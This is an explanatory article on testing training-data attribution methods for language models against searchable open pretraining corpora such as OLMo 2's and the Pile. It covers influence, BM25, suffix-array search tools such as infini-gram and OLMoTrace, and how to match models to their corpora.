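# Checking training-data attribution methods against searchable pretraining corpora

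## What attribution methods claim and how an open corpus can test them

Training-data attribution methods score training documents by how much each one contributed to a particular model output. For a language model, the output might be a correct fact, a wrong date or an insult, and there can be billions of training documents. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute these scores but have had much less success in finding out whether the scores are right, partly because the companies behind the best-known models keep their training data private. A few developers now release a model together with all the text it was trained on, and search tools can find a phrase in that text within seconds, so researchers can independently check some of the scores.

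### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that start out random. Pretraining is the long first stage of setting these parameters. A training program feeds the model a huge collection of text, called the corpus, in small batches. After each batch, it adjusts the parameters to make the text in that batch slightly more probable. A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page, an encyclopedia article or a file of code. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, Liu's 2025 doctoral thesis, puts modern open pretraining corpora at between 3 and 15 trillion tokens, most of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Shorter stages follow, including the ones that turn the model into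 a chatbot, but pretraining uses by far the most data.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted a text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, so a token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss contains one number per parameter, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A document's gradient therefore shows roughly how training on that document would change the model, and many attribution methods work by comparing these gradients.

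*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Marie Curie's birth in Warsaw as an example. Suppose a user types "Marie Curie was born in the city of" and the model continues with "Warsaw". The prompt and the output together are the query. An attribution method takes in the model, the training documents and the query, and returns one number per document. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes this format as common to the whole field. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has about 3.2 billion training documents, so a complete answer for this query would be a list of 3.2 billion numbers. In practice, people look at the documents at the top of the list, which are called the query's proponents.

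*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) sorts attribution methods by the information they use. Some use gradients. The best known of these are influence functions, which estimate a document's effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss, without retraining. Others compare the model's internal states on the document and on the query, or the outputs of a separate text-comparison model. The methods that need the least compute count shared words. BM25, a standard formula of this type, gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so for a given corpus and query it ranks the documents identically whichever model produced the answer.

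### Stating an output and influencing it

Someone who asks for the source of "Warsaw" may be asking which documents say that Curie was born there. A careful reader could settle that document by document without ever running the model. A training document that states the queried fact is a supporting document. (Where the query concerns a behaviour, such as flattery, a supporting document is one that plainly shows the behaviour.)

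Or the person may want to know which documents changed the model so that it answers "Warsaw". That is a question about what would have happened otherwise, and the quantity it asks for is influence. In the form that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give as the classical one:

influence of document z = m(model trained on the whole corpus) − m(model trained on the corpus without z)

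Here m is whatever one chooses to measure. If m is the probability of "Warsaw" after the prompt, a positive value means that the document made that answer more likely. Besides removing a document, one can add a document or change a document's weight. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that these changes correspond to different what-if questions, so a good estimate for one does not carry over to another.

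Worledge and colleagues named the two notions corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support an output, and contributive attribution, which finds training sources that helped produce it. They introduced the names because two research communities were using "attribution" for different things. The confusion persists. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses "attribution" for finding documents that state a fact and "influence" for finding documents that affect the model. A corroborating source need not be in the training data. For example, a biography of Curie published after the model was finished supports the answer "Warsaw" but cannot have influenced the model.

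Within the corpus, too, the documents that influence an answer can differ from those that state it. Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus of 160 billion tokens, then ranked the corpus documents by estimated influence for several thousand factual queries. For the prompt "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top proponent (the document ranked most influential) was a biography of another man named Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. For a query about the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top proponent was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that such documents help the model guess from the associations of a name when it knows nothing about the person. An odd proponent could also be a mistake by the method, and they attribute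 some of theirs to noise. But when they gave the model one extra training step on individual retrieved documents, their method's proponents raised the probability of the right answer more, on average, than sentences that state the fact outright. At least some of the odd documents therefore probably did influence the model's answers.

A document can also state the fact and have almost no influence. As Yu and colleagues note, dozens of differently worded articles may carry the same fact. A model trained without one of the pages that give Curie's birthplace can still learn it from the rest, so the influence of each page, as the formula defines it, may be close to zero, although the pages together may be the entire reason the model says "Warsaw".

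### Why the scores are hard to check

A document's influence is defined by what changes when the model is trained again without that document, so retraining tests influence directly. Nobody can afford this for a large model. Each document tested needs a new pretraining run, and Chang and colleagues note that even one run is expensive.

Measuring a document's effect by retraining without it takes more than one run, because training involves chance. The starting parameters and the order of the documents are random, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that two runs on identical data will generally produce different models. If the probability of "Warsaw" differs between a run with the document and a run without it, the missing document may not be the cause. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise but takes far more computation. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution, measured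 the effect of deleting each of 50 sequences from a training set of only 1,024 short sequences. The model was GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The experiment trained one full model and 50 reduced ones with each of 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. At the same 50 runs per deletion, covering every document behind OLMo 2 32B would take more than 150 billion runs, each of them enormously larger.

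Most researchers who retrain at all therefore remove documents in bulk. They train models on random subsets of the data and check whether the attribution scores predict how the models differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures how much chance affects the results even then. For a small image classifier, rerunning training on the same subset produced about 3.4 times as much variance in the outputs as switching to a different subset did. For GPT-2 on a set of Wikipedia articles, the ratio was 0.39, which is much lower but still far from negligible. The paper's corrections cut the number of runs by a factor of two to five, which helps with small models but still leaves the method impractical for pretraining.

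Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Behavior to Provenance* that, with the proper test unavailable, researchers have often judged attribution by whether the results look plausible, or by indirect measures. If a method returns a page about Curie's childhood for the Warsaw query, the page seems an obvious source, but BM25 would return the same sort of page without any information about the model. Judging by plausibility mostly rewards a method for finding text on the right topic, and it counts against a method that correctly reports a strange influence, such as the wrong Alemayehu.

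Comparisons between methods have not settled the matter either. Yu and colleagues cite contradictory benchmark results, with BM25 outperforming influence functions on some benchmarks and underperforming them on others. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks and found low agreement between methods that draw on different sources of information. They take this to mean that these families of methods capture different, partly overlapping notions of influence, but some of the methods may simply be poor estimators. Determining which explanation is right requires evidence from outside the methods, not just comparisons of their rankings.

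### What a fully open model adds

Liu's thesis distinguishes three degrees of openness. Outsiders can use a proprietary model only through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model comes with its parameters but not its training data. A fully open model comes with its parameters, its complete training data, and the code and recipe used to build it. An outsider can list the training documents that contain a given fact only if the model is fully open. Tools for this include infini-gram and WIMBD, which count and retrieve strings in huge corpora, and OLMoTrace, which marks the passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in its training data.

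Worledge and colleagues write the rule behind such a search as a function that returns 1 if the output appears word for word in the document and 0 if it does not. The function uses no gradients or other information about the model's internals, so its results are independent of the attribution method and can be used to check the method's ranking. For the Curie query, a researcher would collect the documents that contain sentences such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", read those that mention both names and add the ones that state the fact, then check where all these documents rank. If none of them ranks near the top while pages about car parts do, either the model learned the fact indirectly or the scores are wrong.

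A passage in the corpus can match part of a model's answer word for word without stating the claim being checked. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates OLMoTrace with an answer about the singer Celine Dion. One matching passage ends "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and the next begins "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada", so neither match states her birthplace. Documents that do state it surely exist, but someone has to find them and decide which ones count.

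In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) caution users of their tool that a matching document is not evidence that the document caused the output. An experiment by Bouadi and colleagues shows the difference. They trained a model for tables of data on 5,000 artificial tasks and kept a full record of how they had generated each one, including whether it contained a misleading shortcut. Then they scored the tasks with several attribution methods. For a test of shortcut behaviour, the gradient-based method TracIn put shortcut tasks in its top 5% at 1.81 times their normal rate, against 1.60 times for an influence function. But when they removed high-scoring shortcut tasks and retrained the model, removing the influence function's choices did more damage relative to random removal (a gap of 0.030 against 0.023 in ROC-AUC, a measure of classification quality on which 1 is perfect). The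 difference between the methods is modest, and the model is small and handles no text, so the numbers may not transfer to language models. Still, the two tests ranked the methods differently, which is reason enough not to treat a record of how training data was made as a record of what influenced the model.

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by fine-tuning a model on invented facts so that the documents they had written were the only possible source of the answers. This makes the source of the knowledge nearly certain, but only in a small, artificial setting. An open pretraining corpus provides the real data at its full size, but the model could have reached each answer in many ways.

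### Why it matters for safety

Much of this work is done in the hope of tracing an unwanted behaviour to the data that caused it, then removing or counterbalancing that data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how pretraining text affects a model's later behaviour, lists this as a future direction, arguing that knowing which pretraining data matters most would allow more targeted interventions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) applies attribution to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

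Matlin and colleagues recount a case that shows the problem with an inadequate ranking. Coalson and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to find the documents behind toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten only when Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens instead of whole documents and corrected for common words and outliers. They discovered the problem with the document scores because their model was small enough to retrain. The developer of a very large model would have had little way of knowing that deleting the top-scoring documents would barely help.

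Toxic text often contains recognisable words, but many other behaviours can't be identified that way. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that open-ended text can mix facts, style and composition in ways that match no single training example. Factual queries are attractive for testing because their supporting documents are comparatively easy to identify. A method that fails on facts such as birthplaces is hard to trust on behaviours such as deception, but success on facts isn't enough to validate it for behaviours, which may depend on the corpus in a quite different way.

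Researchers can test an attribution method by first confirming that the searchable corpus is the one the model was trained on, then searching it for the queried fact and labelling the documents that state it. Next, they compute attribution scores, usually for a sample of the corpus, and check how high the labelled documents rank and whether a plain word-matching search ranks them higher. Finally, they retrain without the top-ranked documents, at whatever scale is feasible, to see whether the answer changes. Counting how often a fact occurs in the whole corpus takes much less computation but gives cruder evidence of where the model's knowledge came from.

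## How exact search tools find and count text in a training corpus

To check an attribution score against the corpus, a researcher first needs to find the documents that contain a given piece of text. Reading the whole corpus for every query would take too long. The training data of OLMo 2 32B is 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 9.2 terabytes at two bytes per token, and a disk that reads 1.2 gigabytes per second would need more than two hours to read it once. Search tools avoid this by building an index in advance. The design of the index varies between tools and determines which queries a tool supports and how large a corpus it can handle.

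### Infini-gram and the suffix array

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built the *Infini-gram* search engine while studying how well counts of token sequences alone can predict text. Earlier researchers had listed every n-gram (sequence of n tokens) in a table with its frequency. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token sequences alone would fill 28 terabytes, and it could not be used to look up a 20-token sentence. Infini-gram handles strings of any length, with an index of about 10 terabytes for the same corpus.

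The index has two main parts. The token array is the corpus itself, stored as a row of token IDs with a marker between documents. The suffix array lists where each suffix of that row begins, with the suffixes sorted alphabetically. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, so a text of N tokens has N suffixes.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the string "aabaca", in which each letter can stand for a token. With positions numbered from 0, the sorted suffixes are:

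| Rank | Suffix | Starts at position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 5 |
| 1 | aabaca | 0 |
| 2 | abaca | 1 |
| 3 | aca | 3 |
| 4 | baca | 2 |
| 5 | ca | 4 |

The suffix array is the last column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. Each "a" in the string starts a suffix, and sorting puts these suffixes next to each other, at ranks 0 to 3. To count "a", the engine only has to find the first and last ranks of this block, which gives 3 − 0 + 1 = 4. The block for "ab" is rank 2 alone, so its count is 1. The array entry at that rank gives the position of the match, which is 1.

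The engine finds both ends of a block by binary search. It compares the query with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Doubling the corpus adds one step, so a trillion suffixes take about 40. Query length hardly matters, because the slow part is reading text from disk, and the computer reads about 4,000 characters at a time even for a short query. On RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues measured average counting times between 9 and 20 milliseconds for queries of 1 to 1,000 tokens.

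The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token ID (the vocabulary has fewer than 65,536 entries) and five for a position in the suffix array. For 4.6 trillion tokens, the token array takes 9.2 terabytes and the suffix array 23, for a total of 32.2. Building a suffix array requires holding the whole token array in memory, so for large corpora the developers split the text into shards, index each one separately and add up the counts. A researcher who removes documents from a corpus can index just those documents and subtract their counts from the original ones, instead of re-indexing the rest.

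To retrieve a matching document, the engine goes to the match's position in the token array and uses a separate file of document boundaries to find where the document begins and ends. The engine counts occurrences, so a page that repeats a sentence three times adds three to the total.

### Queries that combine several strings

Infini-gram accepts queries that join strings with AND and OR, so a researcher can find passages that mention both Marie Curie and Warsaw. OR takes precedence over AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so "Marie Curie OR Maria Skłodowska AND Warsaw" finds either version of her name together with the city. According to *API Endpoint*, the public service's documentation, the joined strings must lie within 100 tokens of each other by default, and the user can raise this limit to 1,000. A long biography that names Curie at the top and Warsaw several pages later will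 not match.

These combined counts become approximate when any of the strings has more than 50,000 matches, because the engine then examines a random 50,000 of the documents containing that string and estimates the total from those. Users can also raise this limit, to 500,000. For example, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama. If 40 of those occurrences were close to a particular professor's name, a random sample of 50,000 would include fewer than one of the 40 on average, and about four times in ten it would include none. According to the documentation, even a pair of simple words such as "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason. The service marks such counts as approximate, and anyone using them as evidence that a fact is missing from the corpus should look for that mark. Infini-gram's Python package, which runs the engine on the user's own computer, has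 no fixed limit, so a researcher with enough computing power can raise the threshold until the count is exact.

### Corpus-wide statistics and smaller indexes

Infini-gram is the natural choice for finding a known string quickly. Questions about a whole corpus, such as how much of it is duplicated, need a different tool. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) describe one, WIMBD, in *What's In My Big Data?* and use it to analyse ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes.

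WIMBD's counting component goes through every document. When there are few possible values, as with document lengths or web domains, it counts them exactly. There are too many ten-token sequences to hold in memory, so WIMBD converts each one into a short code, called a hash, and counts the hashes. Two sequences occasionally get the same hash, which makes the counts slightly inaccurate. Elazar and colleagues used the same method to find duplicate documents, which make up about half of RedPajama and more than 60% of the Pile, a corpus whose makers deliberately repeated some sources. A sentence with an infini-gram count of 500 may therefore come from one page that appears 500 times.

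WIMBD searches text with Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine that keeps a list of the documents containing each word. It can count the documents that mention a word or phrase, and it accepts combined queries. It therefore suits co-occurrence counts, meaning the number of documents that mention two given entities, when the distance between the names doesn't matter.

Storage becomes the main difficulty for larger collections, such as whole web crawls. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces it with the FM-index, a data structure common in genetics. The index keeps only a sample of the suffix array (every 32nd entry in this version) and a rearranged, compressed copy of the text. The rearranged copy lists, for each suffix in sorted order, the character just before it. In "aabaca", only one suffix begins with "b", and the character before it is "a", so "ab" occurs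 once. The search processes longer queries the same way, one character at a time from the end, so they take longer.

The infini-gram mini index is 44% of the size of the original text. Xu and colleagues put the original infini-gram's index at six times the size of the text, but that ratio fits a suffix array built over single characters, and infini-gram indexes tokens. DCLM-baseline, a web corpus available in both systems, has 4.34 trillion tokens and 16.7 terabytes of text. At seven bytes per token, its infini-gram index takes about 30 terabytes, or 1.8 times the size of the text. Its infini-gram mini index takes 7.5 terabytes, about a quarter as much.

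The smaller index is slower to search. Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds in every corpus that Xu and colleagues indexed, but counting a 1,000-character string took 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline. The public service also handles only one string at a time, without AND or OR. The index's main advantages are that it makes very large collections affordable to search and can find any run of characters, including part of a word.

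### How OLMoTrace marks up an answer

OLMoTrace takes its search strings from a model's answer, whereas with infini-gram and the other tools the user chooses them. Liu and colleagues built it on an infini-gram index of all the text OLMo 2 32B Instruct was trained on: 4,575 billion tokens from pretraining, 34 billion from a shorter second stage and 1.6 billion from the final stage that made it a chatbot. They left out second-stage sources that already appeared in the pretraining data, so the index does not record how many times the model saw those texts.

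The first of OLMoTrace's five steps finds the maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur at least once in the training data and are not part of a longer matching stretch. A span can't start or end in the middle of a word or run past a full stop or a line break. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' tests, contains about 105,000 possible spans, but OLMoTrace needs only one main search for each starting position. For example, suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the answer contains "abb". In the sorted list of suffixes, "abb" would fall between "abaca" and "aca". The suffix that shares the most opening letters with "abb" must be one of these two neighbours. "abaca" shares the first two, so the longest match starting at that position in the answer is "ab".

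Most of these spans are dull phrases, so the second step keeps only those with the lowest span unigram probability, which is the product of the training-data frequencies of the tokens in the span. The number kept is 5% of the answer's token count, or 23 spans for an average answer. Five common tokens that each make up 1% of the data give a product of 10⁻¹⁰, while three rare ones that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter span ranks higher. The developers first kept the longest spans. When they switched to this measure, the average relevance of the top five documents rose from 1.37 to 1.44 on a scale of 0 to 3.

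In the third step, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten snippets of training text for each remaining span, choosing ten at random if there are more. In the fourth step, it merges spans that overlap and snippets from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer as the search text, and colours each document to show high, medium or low relevance.

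The first three steps take 4.46 seconds on average, almost all of it spent reading from disk. Each token in the answer requires about 960 reads, because each of the 12 shards needs about 40 binary-search steps with two reads per step. At 80,000 reads per second, a 458-token answer should take about 5.5 seconds, which is close to the measured time.

### BM25 with a worked example

BM25 adds up one term for each word in the query. A common version of the formula is:

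score(D) = sum over query words t of IDF(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) / (f(t) + k × (1 − b + b × length of D / average length))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

Here f(t) is the number of times the word t occurs in document D, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain t. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rarer words more weight. The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises a document's score, and b sets how heavily the formula penalises long documents. Typical values are k = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

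Take an invented collection of 1,000 documents with an average length of 100 words, in which 10 documents contain "Curie", 200 contain "born" and 20 contain "Warsaw". The rarity weights are 4.56 for "Curie", 1.61 for "born" and 3.89 for "Warsaw". For the query "Curie born Warsaw", five documents would score as follows:

| Document | Length in words | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short article saying that Curie was born in Warsaw | 100 | each word once | 10.05 |
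| Page wrongly saying that Curie was born in Paris and moved to Warsaw | 100 | each word once | 10.05 |
| Long biography that gives her birthplace correctly | 400 | each word once | 4.28 |
| Family-history page | 100 | "born" five times | 3.09 |
| Page calling Maria Skłodowska "a native of the Polish capital" | 100 | none | 0 |

The false page ties with the short article because the formula depends only on which words occur and how often. The last page states the fact correctly but scores zero. Researchers have to test by experiment whether BM25's rankings resemble those that influence methods produce.

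OLMoTrace applies BM25 only to the documents it has already retrieved for one answer. For an answer of average length, these come from at most about 230 snippets. A word's rarity weight therefore depends on that small set, and the same document can score differently for different answers.

### How much a match is worth

To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues had a human expert rate the top five documents for 98 conversations, from 0 for a different topic to 3 for a match with the question's topic and scope. In an early version, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five 1.43. After checking that GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a correlation of 0.73), the developers used it as a judge while adjusting the settings. GPT-4o gave the final version an average of 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. It rated 55% of the top five as 2 or higher, so nearly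 half were too broad or off topic.

Some OLMoTrace matches are informative, while others are only stock phrases. When the model solved a 2024 mathematics competition problem, OLMoTrace found one of its calculation steps word for word in the final-stage training data. By contrast, Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, describes asking Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly placed him at the AI company Anthropic. The documents OLMoTrace displayed had nothing to do with him, and one match was the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a page about someone else.

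Stock phrases are common even in text written by people. In the infini-gram experiments, Liu and colleagues used human-written passages that were not in their corpus of 360 billion tokens. For half of the tokens in these passages, at least the six tokens immediately before them appeared word for word in the corpus. Almost any fluent answer is therefore likely to contain short matches, especially when the corpus is more than ten times as large.

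OLMoTrace's developers warn against reading a match as a cause, and also against treating the retrieved documents as supporting evidence or citations for the answer. But elsewhere in the paper they justify their approach by "the heuristic that such training examples are likely to be influential". That is a reasonable guess for a long and unusual passage, but they don't test it in their experiments, and their ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic.

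### What exact search misses

An exact search for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" will miss "Curie, a native of Warsaw" and every sentence about her birthplace in Polish or French. Searching for "Curie" AND "Warsaw" catches many of the English paraphrases, but someone still has to label which results state where she was born. To find translations, the researcher has to guess the wording in each language. If a search finds nothing, the researcher can therefore conclude only that the corpus lacks the wording they searched for.

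Infini-gram can also miss text that looks identical to the query, because it searches for tokens. In the tokenizer behind most of its indexes, a word that follows a space usually has a different token from the same letters inside a longer word or after a bracket. Searching for "a" counts the standalone word but not the letter elsewhere, and "Curie" after an opening bracket may not match "Curie" after a space. Infini-gram mini avoids this problem by searching raw characters, but its searches are still case-sensitive.

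In computer code, a programmer or a model can reuse a passage and change only the names of its variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, tested how well OLMoTrace finds the source of code altered in a similar way. They cut fragments out of 100,000 code files and replaced some of the frequently repeated words in each fragment with random strings. They then measured how high the tool ranked the original file, using mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct document. An MRR of 100% means the right file always came first.

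OLMoTrace scored 44.3% on 60-token code fragments and 67.3% on 480-token fragments, while a system designed by Gurioli and colleagues scored 89.6% and 99.3%. That system finds similar files with a neural network and then compares overlapping short pieces of code, so a renamed variable affects only a few pieces. In OLMoTrace, each renamed variable breaks a long match into shorter ones that occur in many files. OLMoTrace did better at seven tokens, with 26.1% against 10.5%, because fragments that short seldom contain a renamed word. The published gaps at the longer lengths are probably too wide, because the OLMoTrace figures cover only altered fragments, whereas half the fragments in the other system's test were unaltered. Still, even at 480 tokens OLMoTrace often failed to rank the right file first, although most of the text was unchanged.

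Exact search can find copies with a few changed words if it looks for many short pieces of a text instead of one long string. To check whether test questions had leaked into web data, Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings and calculated what share of them occurred in the corpus. They classed a question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings did. This method would still miss a thorough paraphrase.

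### What the public services cover

Researchers can use public indexes instead of building their own if the public ones cover the data they need. Infini-gram's list of indexes dates from June 2026, and the list in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* dates from July 2026. The dates for OLMoTrace are those of its launch and Willison's test.

| Service | Models and corpora | As of |
|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | Full training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct; the OLMo 2 pretraining mix; DCLM-baseline; Dolma 1.7; RedPajama; the Pile; C4 | June 2026 |
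| infini-gram mini | The Pile; DCLM-baseline; seven Common Crawl collections from January to July 2025 | July 2026 |
| OLMoTrace, in Ai2's online Playground | Three OLMo models at launch, including OLMo 2 32B Instruct; Olmo 3 later | April and November 2025 |

These lists cover several models used in attribution research. The Pile, for example, is the training corpus of the Pythia and GPT-J models. The main gap is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025. Its pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a larger corpus called Dolma 3. Ai2 (2025) describes OlmoTrace as showing which training documents contain text that matches an answer, and the tool worked with Olmo 3 when Willison tried it. But in June 2026, infini-gram's public list had no index of Dolma 3 or of Olmo 3's training data. Users could trace an Olmo 3 answer in the Playground, but they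 couldn't count a string of their choice in the model's training data.

Olmo 3's pretraining mix is public, so a research group can index it with infini-gram's software. At seven bytes per token, the index would take up about 41 terabytes. The RedPajama index took about 48 hours to build on one machine with 128 processors, and at that rate this one would take eight to nine days.

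## Matching the model to its corpus and labelling the source documents

A search result is evidence about a model only if that model trained on the indexed text. Researchers also have to decide which of the matching documents support the queried fact. They need to settle both points before scoring an attribution method, because a mistake in either can make a good method look bad.

### Models that come with their corpus

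Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, is the simplest to work with. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, all trained on the same text from the Pile in the same order. Each model has 154 saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, and the accompanying software reconstructs the exact batch used at every step. If the probability of "Warsaw" after the Curie prompt jumps between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a researcher can list the documents the model trained on in that interval, about 2.1 billion tokens or 0.7% of its training text, and rule out anything it trained on later as a cause of the jump.

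The OLMo models are larger and closer to what people use, but their training has more stages. Pretraining is followed by mid-training, a short stage on selected, high-quality data, and then by the post-training that produces a chatbot. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several open families and found that only OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 give complete access to the data for all three stages. The first OLMo had no mid-training, and only its 7-billion-parameter version has post-training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on the newest family, also names Marin, Apertus and LLM360's K2-V2 as fully open models.

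Some researchers train their own model on a public corpus, as Chang and colleagues did with the English part of C4, a web corpus. Their models had no later training stages, so the 365 million passages of C4 are the only possible sources. They describe releasing prompts, model outputs and a viewer for influential passages, which lets outsiders inspect the rankings but not compute new ones. Another option is Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. Its maker, Pleias, has released small models trained on it, but infini-gram's public list has no index of it, so a researcher would have to build one.

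| Models | Parameters | Pretraining text | Checkpoints and data order | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile: 300 billion tokens read | 154 per model; same order for all sizes, every batch recoverable | None |
| Chang and colleagues' C4 models | 154 million, 1 billion, 8 billion | English C4: 160 billion tokens, read twice | Not part of the described release | None |
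| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | OLMo 2 pretraining mix: about 4.6 trillion tokens | Intermediate checkpoints | Mid-training and post-training, with public data |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix: up to 5.9 trillion tokens read | All intermediate checkpoints; training code public | Mid-training, long-context training and post-training, with public data |

### When the index and the model do not match

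The standard Pythia models trained on 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, leaving out about a tenth of the corpus. A search of the whole Pile can therefore return a page that gives Curie's birthplace but that the model never trained on. A gradient-based attribution method will not expose the mistake, because it can score any text, whether or not the model trained on it. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to count occurrences with their data-loading software.

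Each Pythia size also comes in a second version, trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. That copy has 207 billion tokens, so these models were trained on about 45% of it twice and the rest once. If a search of the ordinary Pile finds 500 copies of a page, the standard model was probably trained on most of them, but the deduplicated version may have been trained on the page only once or twice. The names of the two versions differ only by the ending "deduped".

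With Olmo 3, a researcher could mistakenly search the data pool instead of the data mix. The pool holds 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text that the developers could have used for training, and the mix is the text they used. To make the mix, they sorted web pages by topic and quality, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated high-scoring ones up to seven times. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. A search of the pool would return pages that were not in the training data, and would count a page once even if it appeared seven times in the mix.

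Token counts can also mislead when they come from different tokenizers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, gives the length of the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining as 4 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace's index holds 4.6 trillion, but its developers counted with the tokenizer of another model, Llama 2, which splits text differently. The difference between the two counts therefore doesn't show that the model missed an eighth of the mix.

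The easiest mistake is to leave out a later training stage, because those stages are so small. Olmo 3's mid-training data amounts to 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of pretraining. Of its 236 million documents, 128 million are synthetic questions and answers, including 16 million that the developers generated from Wikipedia. A fact such as Curie's birthplace could well appear there in almost the same form as the query, and a search limited to pretraining data would miss it. The model also trains on this text last, which may give the text extra influence. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) inserted batches of ordinary text at different points in a training run. The model predicted a batch much better just after training on it, but the advantage faded until the model did no better than one that had never seen the batch.

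Post-training data can differ even within a model family. The fine-tuning and preference data for OLMo 2 vary with model size, so Shi and colleagues built a separate infini-gram index for each size. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 also have different post-training data. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model has no single data order for mid-training, because the developers ran that stage twice in parallel and merged the resulting models.

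If it is unclear whether a document was in the training data, the model itself is of little help. Membership inference methods use the probabilities a model gives a text to infer whether it was trained on that text. Shi and colleagues tested 18 of these methods on OLMo 2, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68, meaning it scored a random training text above a random unseen one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

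### Rules for deciding which documents count

After matching the model to its corpus, the researcher needs a rule for recognising supporting documents. The strictest simple rule requires an exact sentence, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". A looser rule accepts any passage containing both "Marie Curie" and "Warsaw", and a still looser one also accepts other names for her or the city. The invented passages below illustrate these rules.

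| Passage | Exact sentence | Both names | Both names, with aliases | States the fact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." | Match | Match | Match | Yes |
| "Maria Skłodowska was born in Warsaw." | No match | No match | Match | Yes |
| "Marie Curie left Warsaw for Paris." | No match | Match | Match | No |
| "True or false: Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | Match | Match | Match | No |
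| "She came from the Polish capital", in an article about Marie Curie | No match | No match | No match | Yes |

To estimate how often a rule accepts the wrong documents, a researcher can read a random sample of its matches. Missed documents are harder to count. If 1,000 of OLMo 2 32B's 3.2 billion documents state a fact, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. Sampling from the matches of a looser rule works better. For example, the researcher can read 200 of the passages that mention both Curie and Warsaw but lack the exact sentence, and estimate how many supporting documents the strict rule missed. That estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out documents that both rules missed.

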